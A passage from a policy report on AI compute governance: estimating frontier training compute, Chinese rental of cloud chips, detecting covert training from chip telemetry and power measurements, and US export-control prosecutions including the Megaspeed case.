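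Invoices alone are less useful. At full speed the 43.2 million hours would give 1.5 × 10^26 operations, so an official with only the bill could rule out a 10^27 run but could not tell whether the developer had crossed 10^26. If a developer rents from three companies, each sees only part of the total. A company also cannot tell from a bill whether the customer was training a model or running one, because that would take readings from the chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that could securely count their own operations and report the total without revealing the customer's data, but the workshop report treats this as research still to be done.

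### Estimating from outside

When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders guess the inputs to the same two formulas. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public, but the number of training tokens has to come from the developer. For a closed model, both numbers are usually secret, so analysts estimate compute from the hardware instead.

Epoch AI maintains a database of notable models, with training compute estimates for many of them, and grades each entry by confidence. The highest grade means the true value is probably within a factor of three of the estimate, and the lowest allows a factor of about thirty. With a factor of three, an estimate of 5 × 10^25 covers a range from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, so the model would be above the EU threshold but could be on either side of the American one.

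Epoch AI also tracks large data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. A site's power capacity can be used to estimate the compute of a training run. According to Epoch AI, an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so a 100-megawatt site could hold about 71,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. If all of them trained one model for 90 days at 40 percent of peak performance, the run would total 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. But the run may have lasted 60 to 120 days, at 30 to 50 percent of peak, on anywhere from a third of the site to all of it. Those ranges alone give totals from about 4 × 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

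Chip ownership is a looser guide to training compute. Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. It also counts chips when the manufacturer books the sale, weeks or months before they are running. Google owns its chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that its TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Together they could do about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. But Google also uses them for search, advertising and cloud customers, so even this fairly narrow range does little to narrow the estimate of the compute used to train any one model.

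The largest models were probably trained with around 10^27 FLOP or more. Epoch AI put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26, the highest estimate in its database at the time. O'Gara and colleagues cite growth of more than fourfold a year in the largest runs, which would have brought the record to about 2 × 10^27 by the middle of 2026. Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 fits this, but he gave it in a political argument, and the page reporting it shows no calculation. Training compute does not rise with every new model. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A 10^27 run would need about 325,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, or a smaller number of newer chips.

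### What missing cloud records cost

The same lack of records affects export policy, because Chinese companies can train models on rented chips outside China. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips equal about 37,500 H100e, and running them for 90 days at 40 percent utilization would give roughly 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. Such deals were legal when Carnegie wrote in May 2026, before the November rule brought large rentals under the controls.

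Nobody has published a total for these rentals. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. For the upper figure, she started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025 and removed sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million. She then removed the chips that serve leading US developers, which left about 11 million, and sorted through the smaller buyers to reach 9 million.

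The lower figure comes from press reports of particular deals. It is probably too small because it includes only the deals that reporters heard about, but King thinks the true number is probably near it if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's simulation gave about 1 million. The upper figure is only a ceiling, because it would require Chinese companies to rent every available chip.

The gap between King's bounds matters because, by King's count, even 670,000 rented H100e would raise China's AI compute by more than 60 percent. That implies a stock of at most 1.1 million H100e inside China, which 9 million rented H100e would increase ninefold. King's upper bound is more than 13 times the lower. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is narrower, with a top about 5.5 times its bottom, even though smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies invoice their customers. The two ranges are not strictly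 comparable, because Epoch AI's is a 90 percent interval and King's is a pair of bounds.

Estimating how much compute Chinese companies rent by subtracting the chips in China from the companies' estimated needs gives an uncertain result. ChinaTalk's figure for those needs can change by almost a million H100e depending on the assumed utilisation, which is about as much as its whole estimate of the rented amount.

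Cloud companies could use their billing records to measure most of the compute rented by customers with a Chinese parent company. Each would add up those customers' chip-hours and report the total. Some customers will have signed up through a Singapore or Malaysian subsidiary, so the cloud companies would need to research ownership as exporters do for buyers. Someone would also have to remove duplicates. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again to its own customers, so the same chip-hour could appear in two reports.

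## Detecting training from chip telemetry and power

A cloud bill doesn't show whether the customer trained a model or ran one, so anyone checking a developer's compute total must find out what the chips were doing. Training leaves traces in the chips' power draw and in telemetry, the readings that hardware reports about itself. In four papers from June to November 2026, researchers tested how well software can recognise those traces on the chip, at its power cable and at the data centre's electricity meter.

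### Why training leaves a physical trace

A training step starts with a forward pass, in which the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. Inference needs only forward passes. In training, the chips then run a backward pass to work out how much each parameter contributed to the errors, and the optimiser update changes the parameters. On a large job each chip handles only part of the batch, so the chips also have to exchange their results before the update.

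Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens, because the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. A developer can't avoid the extra work without giving up the weight updates. This doesn't identify training on its own, because a chip that runs inference on three times as many tokens does just as much arithmetic. The pattern over time is a better clue than total arithmetic or the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, which was the same as in training for 35 percent of the 286 deliberately difficult non-training set-ups that Rahman and Tajdari tried on an H100.

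The chips in a large training job calculate together at nearly full power, pause to exchange results, and start again, often about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for AI servers, reports that an H100's power falls by about 80 percent within milliseconds during the exchange. With a fall that large, the power draw of a job on 50,000 chips would swing between 35 and 7 megawatts at every step. Ko and Zhu (2025), who modelled the effect on power grids in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assumed a fall of only about 30 percent, with the high-power phase filling 55 to 80 percent of each cycle.

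The direction of the change is also somewhat uncertain. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike in power during the exchange instead of a fall. Software that looks only for a regular cycle can work in either case, but how easily a distant meter can detect the swing depends on its size.

### Nine readings from the chip

Nvidia's chips come with a software library that reports their condition. Rahman and Tajdari use it to read nine counters once a second: how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic to and from the rest of the computer. The readings don't expose any of the model or its training data. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chip, whereas the detailed profiling tool used in an earlier project made programs take 13 to 54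 times as long.

The software cuts the readings into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and turns each window into 166 numbers called features. Of these, 117 are statistics on the nine counters, thirteen for each, such as the average, the spread and the highest value. Another 15 measure how closely power, memory use and processor activity resemble their own values 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds earlier. If a chip repeatedly draws 650 watts for six seconds and then 400 watts for four, readings ten seconds apart always match and the ten-second feature for power is close to 1. Requests from many users arrive irregularly, so inference would usually give a value nearer 0. The remaining features include how fast memory fills up at the start of a job.

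One reading per second is too slow to follow a cycle that lasts a second, so the features have to rely on slower patterns and on the relations between counters. A linear model reached 89.8 percent accuracy, while a random forest of 400 trees reached 98.2 percent. XGBoost reached 98.1 percent, so the choice between tree methods made little difference.

Rahman and Tajdari trained and tested the forest on 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 chip-hours, on nine Nvidia chip models ranging from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They kept all windows from one run on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the forest could not score well by recognising a run it had already seen. It correctly identified 98.9 percent of the training windows and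 wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. Cutting the window from 30 seconds to 5 made almost no difference.

The researchers also compared one desktop chip's reported power with the power measured by a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary workloads, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to an extra 0.97 watts at the plug, so the power counter is accurate enough when nobody tampers with it.

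A forest classifier trained on eight chip models recognised ordinary workloads on the ninth at least 99.4 percent of the time. One trained on a single consumer card often got fewer than half of the data-centre cases right. A regulator would therefore need examples from several kinds of chip, but perhaps not from every new model. The test covered only Nvidia hardware, so it does not show whether the method works on Google's, AMD's or Huawei's chips. The largest machine tested had eight chips, whereas a run near the legal thresholds uses thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect big jobs to be easier to recognise because the chips exchange so much data. Their eight-chip results support this, but they did not test it on a cluster.

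On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy falls to between 43 and 87 percent, though concealment also raises the cost of training.

### How many flags would be right

The base rate, here the share of jobs that really are covert training, limits what the classifier can do on its own. Suppose a cloud company applies it to 100,000 jobs that customers have declared as something other than training, and one in 1,000 is covert training:

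caught = 98.9% of 100 ≈ 99

false alarms = 3.06% of 99,900 ≈ 3,057

share of flags that are right = 99 ÷ (99 + 3,057) ≈ 3%

In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, 97.4 percent of the same classifier's flags were correct because a little over half of the windows came from training runs.

The example applies error rates for 30-second windows to whole jobs, which is pessimistic in one respect. A day-long job has 2,880 such windows, and the company could require most of them to be classified as training before it acted. This would remove random errors, but it would not help with a program that isn't training but looks like it throughout, because the classifier would make the same mistake in every window.

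Checking fewer jobs helps more, as it does with shipments. A run at the EU threshold needs roughly 10,000 H100s for a month, and billing records show which customers use close to that many. If only 200 of the 100,000 jobs were large enough to matter, and 20 of those were covert training, the classifier would catch nearly all 20 and raise five or six false alarms, so about 78 percent of its flags would be right.

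The forest also gives each window a probability, so its operator can choose the threshold for a flag. A regulator might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a large run, while a cloud company would worry more about wrongly accusing its customers. Training is lawful, and the software can only flag jobs that look like training, so someone has to compare each flagged job with what the customer declared.

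### At the chip's power cable

An inspector who doesn't trust the chip's own readings can measure its current from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. The coil senses the magnetic field around the wires, which changes with the current, and needs no electrical contact. It took 10 million readings a second for five seconds, giving 50 million readings of a single quantity, while the chip's nine counters would give 45 readings in total over the same period.

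Researchers made 930 recordings of 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and of 25 programs unrelated to language models. Software reduced each recording to 30 features, most of which describe how the signal divides between slow and fast fluctuations. None depends on the absolute strength of the current. One random forest then classified each recording as AI or non-AI work, and another classified the AI work as training or inference.

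The software sorted recordings of language models that it had not seen before into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy. Labelling every recording as training would have been 55 percent accurate. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so its current fluctuates less than in the other phases and has a recognisable mix of frequencies.

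Almost all of the useful signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, so keeping only one reading in 256 still gave about 95 percent accuracy. At two bytes a reading, this reduces the data from about 1.7 terabytes per chip per day to less than 7 gigabytes.

The inference recordings covered the phase in which a model reads a prompt but not the phase in which it writes an answer, whereas commercial services do both. They also came from one chip.

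Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the published classifiers on recordings from another H200 set-up with the same type of probe. One version labelled all of his prompt-reading windows as training, while another mislabelled only 2.4 percent of them. His equipment sampled and filtered the signal differently, which may account for part of the disagreement. Still, the results are a reason for caution when using a classifier outside the laboratory where it was built.

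### Comparing the current with declared work

Kimpson's method does not need to learn from examples of training. The operator declares what a chip will do, inspectors record its current during that work, and software later raises an alarm if the current looks different from the recording. He recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling.

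The software is an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees. Each tree picks one of 25 features at random, splits the recordings' five-second windows at a random value of that feature, and repeats this within each group. An unusual window is isolated after a few splits, while a typical one takes more. The average number of splits needed to isolate a window gives its score for how unusual it is. Kimpson scored a separate set of recordings of declared work and set the alarm threshold at the level that 5 percent of them exceeded. To avoid reacting to single odd windows, the monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

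On the test day, the recordings contained 188 complete episodes of training during work declared as inference, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically three seconds after the episode began. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, so those detections are weaker evidence. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

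That false-alarm rate is for one chip. At the same rate per chip, inspectors monitoring a cluster of 1,000 chips would receive more than 100 false alarms an hour. The estimate is also rough, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during that half hour of inference, but the true rate during inference could still be as high as about six false alarms an hour.

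The method depends on the quality of the recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time, which an inspector would notice at once. When he left idle time out of the examples used to fit the forest but kept it in the set used to fix the threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms at all. Recordings that included some training could also cause the monitor to miss training without any sign of failure, so inspectors have to watch the chip while they make the recordings.

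Inspectors can check whether a monitor has silently failed by running known training. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the failed one flagged 0.17 percent. The known training should resemble what the inspectors are looking for, since in some tests the monitor still caught obvious training after it had stopped detecting less obvious cases. Recording on several days also helps. When Kimpson took his examples from only a few minutes of one run, the software flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

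An alarm from this monitor means that the chip is running undeclared work, which may be harmless. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time while the chip ran undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which is not in itself a violation. A commercial cloud company would have to declare a very long list of work, because its customers constantly change models and programs. The approach is much better suited to a facility that has promised to do a few specific things, such as running one company's finished models, than to one that rents chips to everybody.

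### At the data centre's electricity meter

A meter on a data centre's power supply measures the combined draw of thousands of chips without access to any of them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether software could find the training cycle in such a meter's readings. They used only simulated data because they had no measurements from a real data centre.

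In their simulated building, one main job used 90 percent of the AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs used the rest. The main job was either a large training run or inference. They took the training pattern from Ko and Zhu, who had based it on published measurements, and built the inference pattern themselves without checking it against measured data.

The cycle is harder to find because training speeds up and slows down. All the chips wait for the slowest one, so a hot chip or a congested network link delays the whole job. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency detected 98 percent of runs when the cycle was steady, but only 59 percent when its frequency typically wandered by 0.1 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for following a faint tone whose pitch changes.

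The tracker starts with five minutes of readings. It cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates how much the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then compares each frequency with the others in the same frame:

L(j, f) = ln(strength of frequency f in frame j) − ln(median strength in frame j)

An L of 2 means that a frequency is about 7.4 times as strong as the typical one in that frame. Next the tracker looks for the path through the frames with the highest total L, and subtracts one point for every step the path moves up or down in frequency. It finds this path with a recursion:

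best(1, f) = L(1, f)

best(j, f) = L(j, f) + max over g of [best(j − 1, g) − |f − g|]

V = highest value of best(36, f) ÷ 36

Here f and g are indices of the frequency steps, and best(j, f) is the score of the best path that ends at frequency f in frame j. The recursion works because the best path to a given point must extend one of the best paths to the previous frame, so the program can discard all the others. There are about 10^49 possible paths through 36 frames, but the program needs only about 18,500 comparisons.

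A made-up example with three frames and three neighbouring frequencies shows the steps:

| Frequency (cycles a second) | L, frame 1 | L, frame 2 | L, frame 3 | Best, frame 1 | Best, frame 2 | Best, frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9375 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.0000 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.0625 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The highest-scoring path starts at 1.0000, loses one point for moving up to 1.0625 and stays there, for a total of 2 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 6 and a V of 2. The best path that never changes frequency scores 5. Inference produces occasional strong frequencies, but they change erratically, so a path that followed them would lose most of its points in penalties.

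Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold for V so that V exceeded it in 1 percent of simulated windows with no large training run. The tracker then detected every run whose frequency typically wandered by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96 percent of runs at the most extreme wandering they tested. These detection rates are close to the best any test could achieve on the same simulated data.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Averaging over a full second was just as harmful, because it blends the high and low parts of a one-second cycle. A meter that filters out fast fluctuations before sampling, as many do, would need about 3.4 readings a second. These requirements are modest, but utility billing meters usually record totals every 15 or 30 minutes, so an inspector would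 have to install a different meter.

A 1 percent false-alarm rate for each five-minute window means about three false alarms a day at every building. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows. They compared each window's V with 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run and calculated p, roughly the share of those that scored at least as high. They then converted p into a measure of evidence:

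e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

The program multiplies the e values of successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window that ranks above all 5,000 comparison windows has an e value of about 35, so two in a row multiply to about 1,250 and trigger an alarm after ten minutes. An average window has an e value of about 0.7, which shrinks the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this test raised three false alarms.

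### What a real building would add

Ordinary work can also follow a regular cycle, for example when servers only read prompts or when computers work through a large batch of questions overnight. Kimpson and colleagues also found that the power management of an Nvidia A100 produced a regular fluctuation at between 0.31 and 0.45 cycles a second. They suggest keeping a list of known harmless cycles for each building, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments.

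Training cycles may also be slower than the simulation assumed. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose power swings repeated at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds. The tracker searches only for cycles shorter than about 3.3 seconds, so it would miss the slower of these jobs even if their operators did nothing to hide them. Inspectors could search lower frequencies with longer frames, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this.

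Data centres are also beginning to smooth their demand, because sudden swings of many megawatts can destabilise the grid. The power supply in *EasyRider* spreads each change over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that removed the training pulses completely from a region-scale cluster. Where an operator smooths demand for good engineering reasons, the meter on the building's supply may show no training pulses, and inspectors would need another meter closer to the chips.

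Grid operators' measurements are another possible source of data. When one training job runs across several campuses, the same cycle appears in each campus's power demand, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*. SCADA, a type of control system that grid operators use to monitor their equipment, usually collects readings every few seconds. That is too slow to follow a one-second cycle directly, but a half-minute cycle would be visible.

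### Measuring how much computing took place

The laws measure a training run by its number of operations, which detecting a training cycle does not reveal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the energy per operation varies too much to estimate this number from energy use. On A100 chips, 16-bit arithmetic used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending on factors such as the numbers being multiplied. At those rates, 10^25 operations would take 3.1 to 6.1 gigawatt-hours, excluding the power the chips draw when idle.

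The researchers expressed the uncertainty as the largest amount of hidden computing that a meter reading could not rule out, as a share of the machine's full-speed capacity in its declared number format. In the worst case the share was 116 percent, which is possible because a chip can do more operations in a shorter number format. This figure is an upper limit and probably too high, since it assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its most unfavourable value at once. In hardware experiments, the researchers showed that hidden work worth at least 41 percent of capacity could go unnoticed.

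If inspectors rerun the declared work on their own chips and know the clock speed of the operator's chips, the upper limit on hidden work falls to 34 percent of capacity. Nobody can currently verify that clock speed from outside. With further assumptions about the kind of work that might be hidden and the state of the chips, the limit falls to 5.9 percent. All measurements come from A100s, and the calculation treats one chip at a time, so the figure for a whole building could be quite different.

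### Who has to be trusted

Measurements taken closer to the chip can reveal more about its workload, but they also make an inspector more dependent on equipment the operator controls.

| Measuring point | Evidence so far | Main result | What an inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models | 98.2% accuracy | The software and circuits that report the readings |
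| Chip's power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 930 recordings on one H200 | 97% accuracy | The probe, and whoever guards it |
| Chip's power cable, compared with declared work (Kimpson) | 23.4 hours on one H200 | All 188 training episodes found | The probe and the recordings of declared work |
| Building's electricity meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulation | At least 96% detection at 1% false alarms | The meter, and the inspector's knowledge of what lies behind it |

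The chip's counters work best when a cloud company monitors its own customers, because the company controls the operating system beneath the customers' programs and can collect the readings itself. They are much less useful to a regulator who suspects the company, because an operator with full control of a server can report any numbers it likes. Rahman and Tajdari list three things that would prevent this: a protected way to read the counters, a hardware key (much like the one in location verification) that signs the readings as they leave the chip, and a check at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Protected counters of this kind don't exist yet.

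*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that would remain usable even if neither the server nor the chip could be trusted. It runs test calculations on the chip and measures their timing and memory behaviour, which change when other work is using the same hardware. The results are statistical signs that a chip is busy, and the paper presents them as a complement to other checks.

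A probe on the power cable bypasses the operator's software entirely, but somebody has to install one on each chip and stop anyone from moving it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would require inspectors to be on site almost continuously. Neither cable study tested one probe on several chips, so a building with 10,000 chips might need 10,000 probes. The probe also misses any power the chip draws through its slot in the server. A building meter needs far less equipment, and inspectors can seal it like any other meter, but they have to know the wiring well enough to be sure no power reaches the chips by another route.

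### What is already in use

Cloud companies already collect chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection, and Ansari considers these records the most readily available form of monitoring. He also considers software that recognises training ready for clouds whose customers cooperate. Earlier classifiers reached 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Chips that securely count their own operations are much further off. Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to make up enough of the world's chips.

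In April 2026, Ansari reported finding no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power. Researchers have since begun to publish them, but from single chips and a simulation. None of the four papers on detecting training includes a test on real customers' jobs.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service is the closest thing to a large deployment. It collects power and temperature, two of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used. The service can verify that a chip is genuine, but this doesn't protect the readings, because the operator can alter the software they pass through. Nvidia would need to protect the readings and test a classifier before the service could support claims about who was training what.

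A cloud company could run the missing test of these classifiers more easily than a regulator could, because it controls its servers' operating systems and knows what jobs its own engineers run. It could apply a classifier to those jobs for a few months and count the mistakes before using it on any customer.

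## Turning a lead into a prosecution

A classifier's flag, a gap in trade figures or a missing serial number gives investigators a reason to look further. For a conviction in the United States, prosecutors have to prove that a particular person sent a controlled item abroad without the required licence and knew what they were doing.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Identifying the chip is usually easy, because an invoice or a serial number gives the model and the data sheet gives its TPP. BIS issues the licences, so it can look up whether anyone had one. Determining whether the sale needed a licence is harder, because that depends on the date, the destination and the buyer's ultimate parent. An A800 could go to China without a licence in September 2023 but not in December. In 2025 an H100 could generally go without a licence to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, so the case against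 a seller who shipped one there depends mostly on what the seller knew about where the chip would go next.

The export regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability", as the lawyer Michael Huneke explains in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* (2025). Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that someone deliberately ignored the facts or avoided learning them. For example, a reseller might sell 500 AI servers to a six-month-old company, ask where it will install them, get no answer and ship them anyway. BIS could argue that the reseller was aware of a high probability that the servers would go to China, even if it didn't know they would.

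A criminal conviction also requires a wilful violation, which generally means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. BIS can impose a civil fine on a company for exporting without a required licence even if nobody there realised it needed one.

The civil maximum is about $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Applied Materials had shipped $126 million of equipment, so its $252 million settlement was the most BIS could impose. David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that the limits were too low, and compared the $374,000 with up to $1.2 million under the law on arms exports, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). The $374,000 limit rarely applies to AI servers, because twice the value is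 higher for any sale above $187,000 and a single H100 server usually costs more than that.

Huneke considers the $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, the first major corporate case to rest on "high probability" instead of actual knowledge. The case is an imperfect test of that standard because Cadence also pleaded guilty to a crime and, as Huneke notes, its own staff in China had tried to get around the controls. A company that had only ignored warning signs might fight harder in court.

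Under the broad definition of knowledge, a flag from an exporter's screening software can also become evidence of what the company knew if a manager overrides it without asking any questions. A single flag is weak evidence, because most flags are false when diversion is rare. A flag followed by an evasive answer from the customer comes much closer to showing awareness of a high probability of diversion.

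### Evidence of what people knew

Private messages are often the best evidence of what a defendant knew. In March 2026 US authorities accused Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips to China through fake buyers in Thailand. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes messages from the court records. In March 2024 Kelly allegedly sent Zheng a draft pitch that mentioned buyers in China. Zheng replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", and explained that it would draw the US government's attention to an "embargo violation". If the messages are genuine, they show that Zheng knew the chips were going to China and that sending them there was illegal.

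In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. One company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and an order for 500 more servers also fell through. Prosecutors could still bring a case even though the alleged plan failed, because conspiracy is itself a crime, so they don't have to prove that any chip reached China.

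Payments and paperwork can serve the same purpose. In Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of a Houston company, received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, nearly a third of the value of the chips in the case. He and others also falsified the shipping papers, which an honest exporter would have no reason to do.

Software can search millions of messages for a model number or match bank transfers to invoices. But agents first have to obtain the messages, usually with a warrant, and a witness has to explain to a jury where they came from.

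### The steps and who may take them

| Step | Who takes it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Request for company records | BIS agents, or prosecutors with a grand jury subpoena | A company within reach of US law |
| Interview | Agents of BIS, Homeland Security Investigations or the FBI | The person's consent, unless a court or grand jury orders testimony |
| End-use check abroad | BIS agents | The host government's agreement, and normally the company's |
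| Search of premises, phones or accounts | Federal agents in the US, local police abroad | In the US, a judge's warrant based on probable cause |
| Undercover purchase or sale | Federal agents | A suspect who is willing to commit the crime without pressure |
| Arrest on a complaint | Federal agents and prosecutors | A judge's finding of probable cause |
| Indictment | A grand jury, at a prosecutor's request | Probable cause |
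| Extradition | The government of the country where the suspect is | Usually a treaty, and an act that is a crime in both countries |

Probable cause is a reasonable basis for believing that someone committed a crime, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a jury needs to convict. A complaint lets agents arrest a suspect quickly, but a grand jury must then approve the formal charges. The authorities arrested Zheng on 22 March, but Gerut reported in May that the government still had until June to decide whether to charge him and the others formally. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) had already called the case an indictment in April.

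US agents lose most of their powers at the border. They can subpoena Nvidia's sales records in California, but they can't search a warehouse in Johor, Malaysia. Extradition is also difficult if the suspect's country has no similar export rule. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so prosecutors can charge a Chinese buyer but probably won't be able to try one who stays in China.

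### The Megaspeed investigation

Commerce opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 after identifying suspicious activity through "proactive monitoring", according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), which goes through the two departments' joint statement. Business Today described this as "monitoring systems", but the statement's wording doesn't establish that software found anything. Megaspeed's imports may have been enough to raise suspicion. The government began investigating after the company started importing billions of dollars of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia, according to a New York Times report relayed in IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy*. An analyst could notice imports on that scale by sorting customs records by importer.

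In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of both direct and indirect sales. The indirect sales would include chips inside other companies' servers. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the next month, and the joint statement gives no reason for the decision.

Singapore had already been investigating for four months. In February 2025, its police and customs service opened a case into several companies, including Megaspeed, over suspected false declarations about server purchases. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), no other country had asked for the investigation. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its police were investigating whether someone had lied about where the servers were going.

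On 24 June 2025, investigators from both countries interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le. BIS agents interviewed her while visiting the company for a voluntary end-use check, which the ministry says is how Singapore learned of the American interest in her. Singapore's police also impounded her passport.

The police then needed evidence from abroad. Servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and to show that a declaration was false, the police had to find out whether the servers had gone on to another country. They wanted information from the server maker Super Micro, which gave limited cooperation. Singapore asked the US authorities for help on 7 July 2025 and several more times from September, but by November 2026 it had received little. This account comes from the ministry, which is defending its own handling of the case, so it is one-sided.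 CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help* reports the same from a source, who may have been a Singaporean official.

In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They issued a warning, returned her passport on 26 February and barred her from coming back. She left that day. US prosecutors had announced no charge against her in the eight months she couldn't leave, and without a charge they had no basis for requesting extradition. Singapore is still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the case began.

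The US case changed hands in the meantime. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS investigators asking for a meeting about the case. He wrote that Jeff Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had allowed him to contact them. The investigators refused to meet, partly because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the investigation. They forwarded the email to Kessler, who told them to handle the case according to the regulations.

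Some investigators feared that Nvidia's contact with senior officials could compromise the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to suspend its work and took over. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, which relays the same New York Times report, notes that the sequence doesn't establish that Nvidia's email caused the transfer or led to favourable treatment for the company. Nvidia says it contacts officials to share information and seek guidance.

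The transfer had a drawback either way, because Commerce could have restricted Megaspeed through administrative measures, which need less evidence than a criminal case. Other agencies had proposed putting the company on the Entity List, but Commerce didn't do so until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the end-use check. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but that is a weak reason here because Huang had met the agents in person and Nvidia had already stopped selling to her company.

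The joint statement of 16 November promised to pursue Megaspeed "for any criminal conduct that may have occurred". It announced no charges against the company or Huang, and prosecutors appear to have filed none by the end of that month. According to MeriTalk, Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that investigators have reached no conclusion on press reports that Huang was a Chinese spy. China calls the reports groundless. Megaspeed denies breaking the law and says that inspections by US and Malaysian officials and by Nvidia found no violations.

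### What the blacklisting proves

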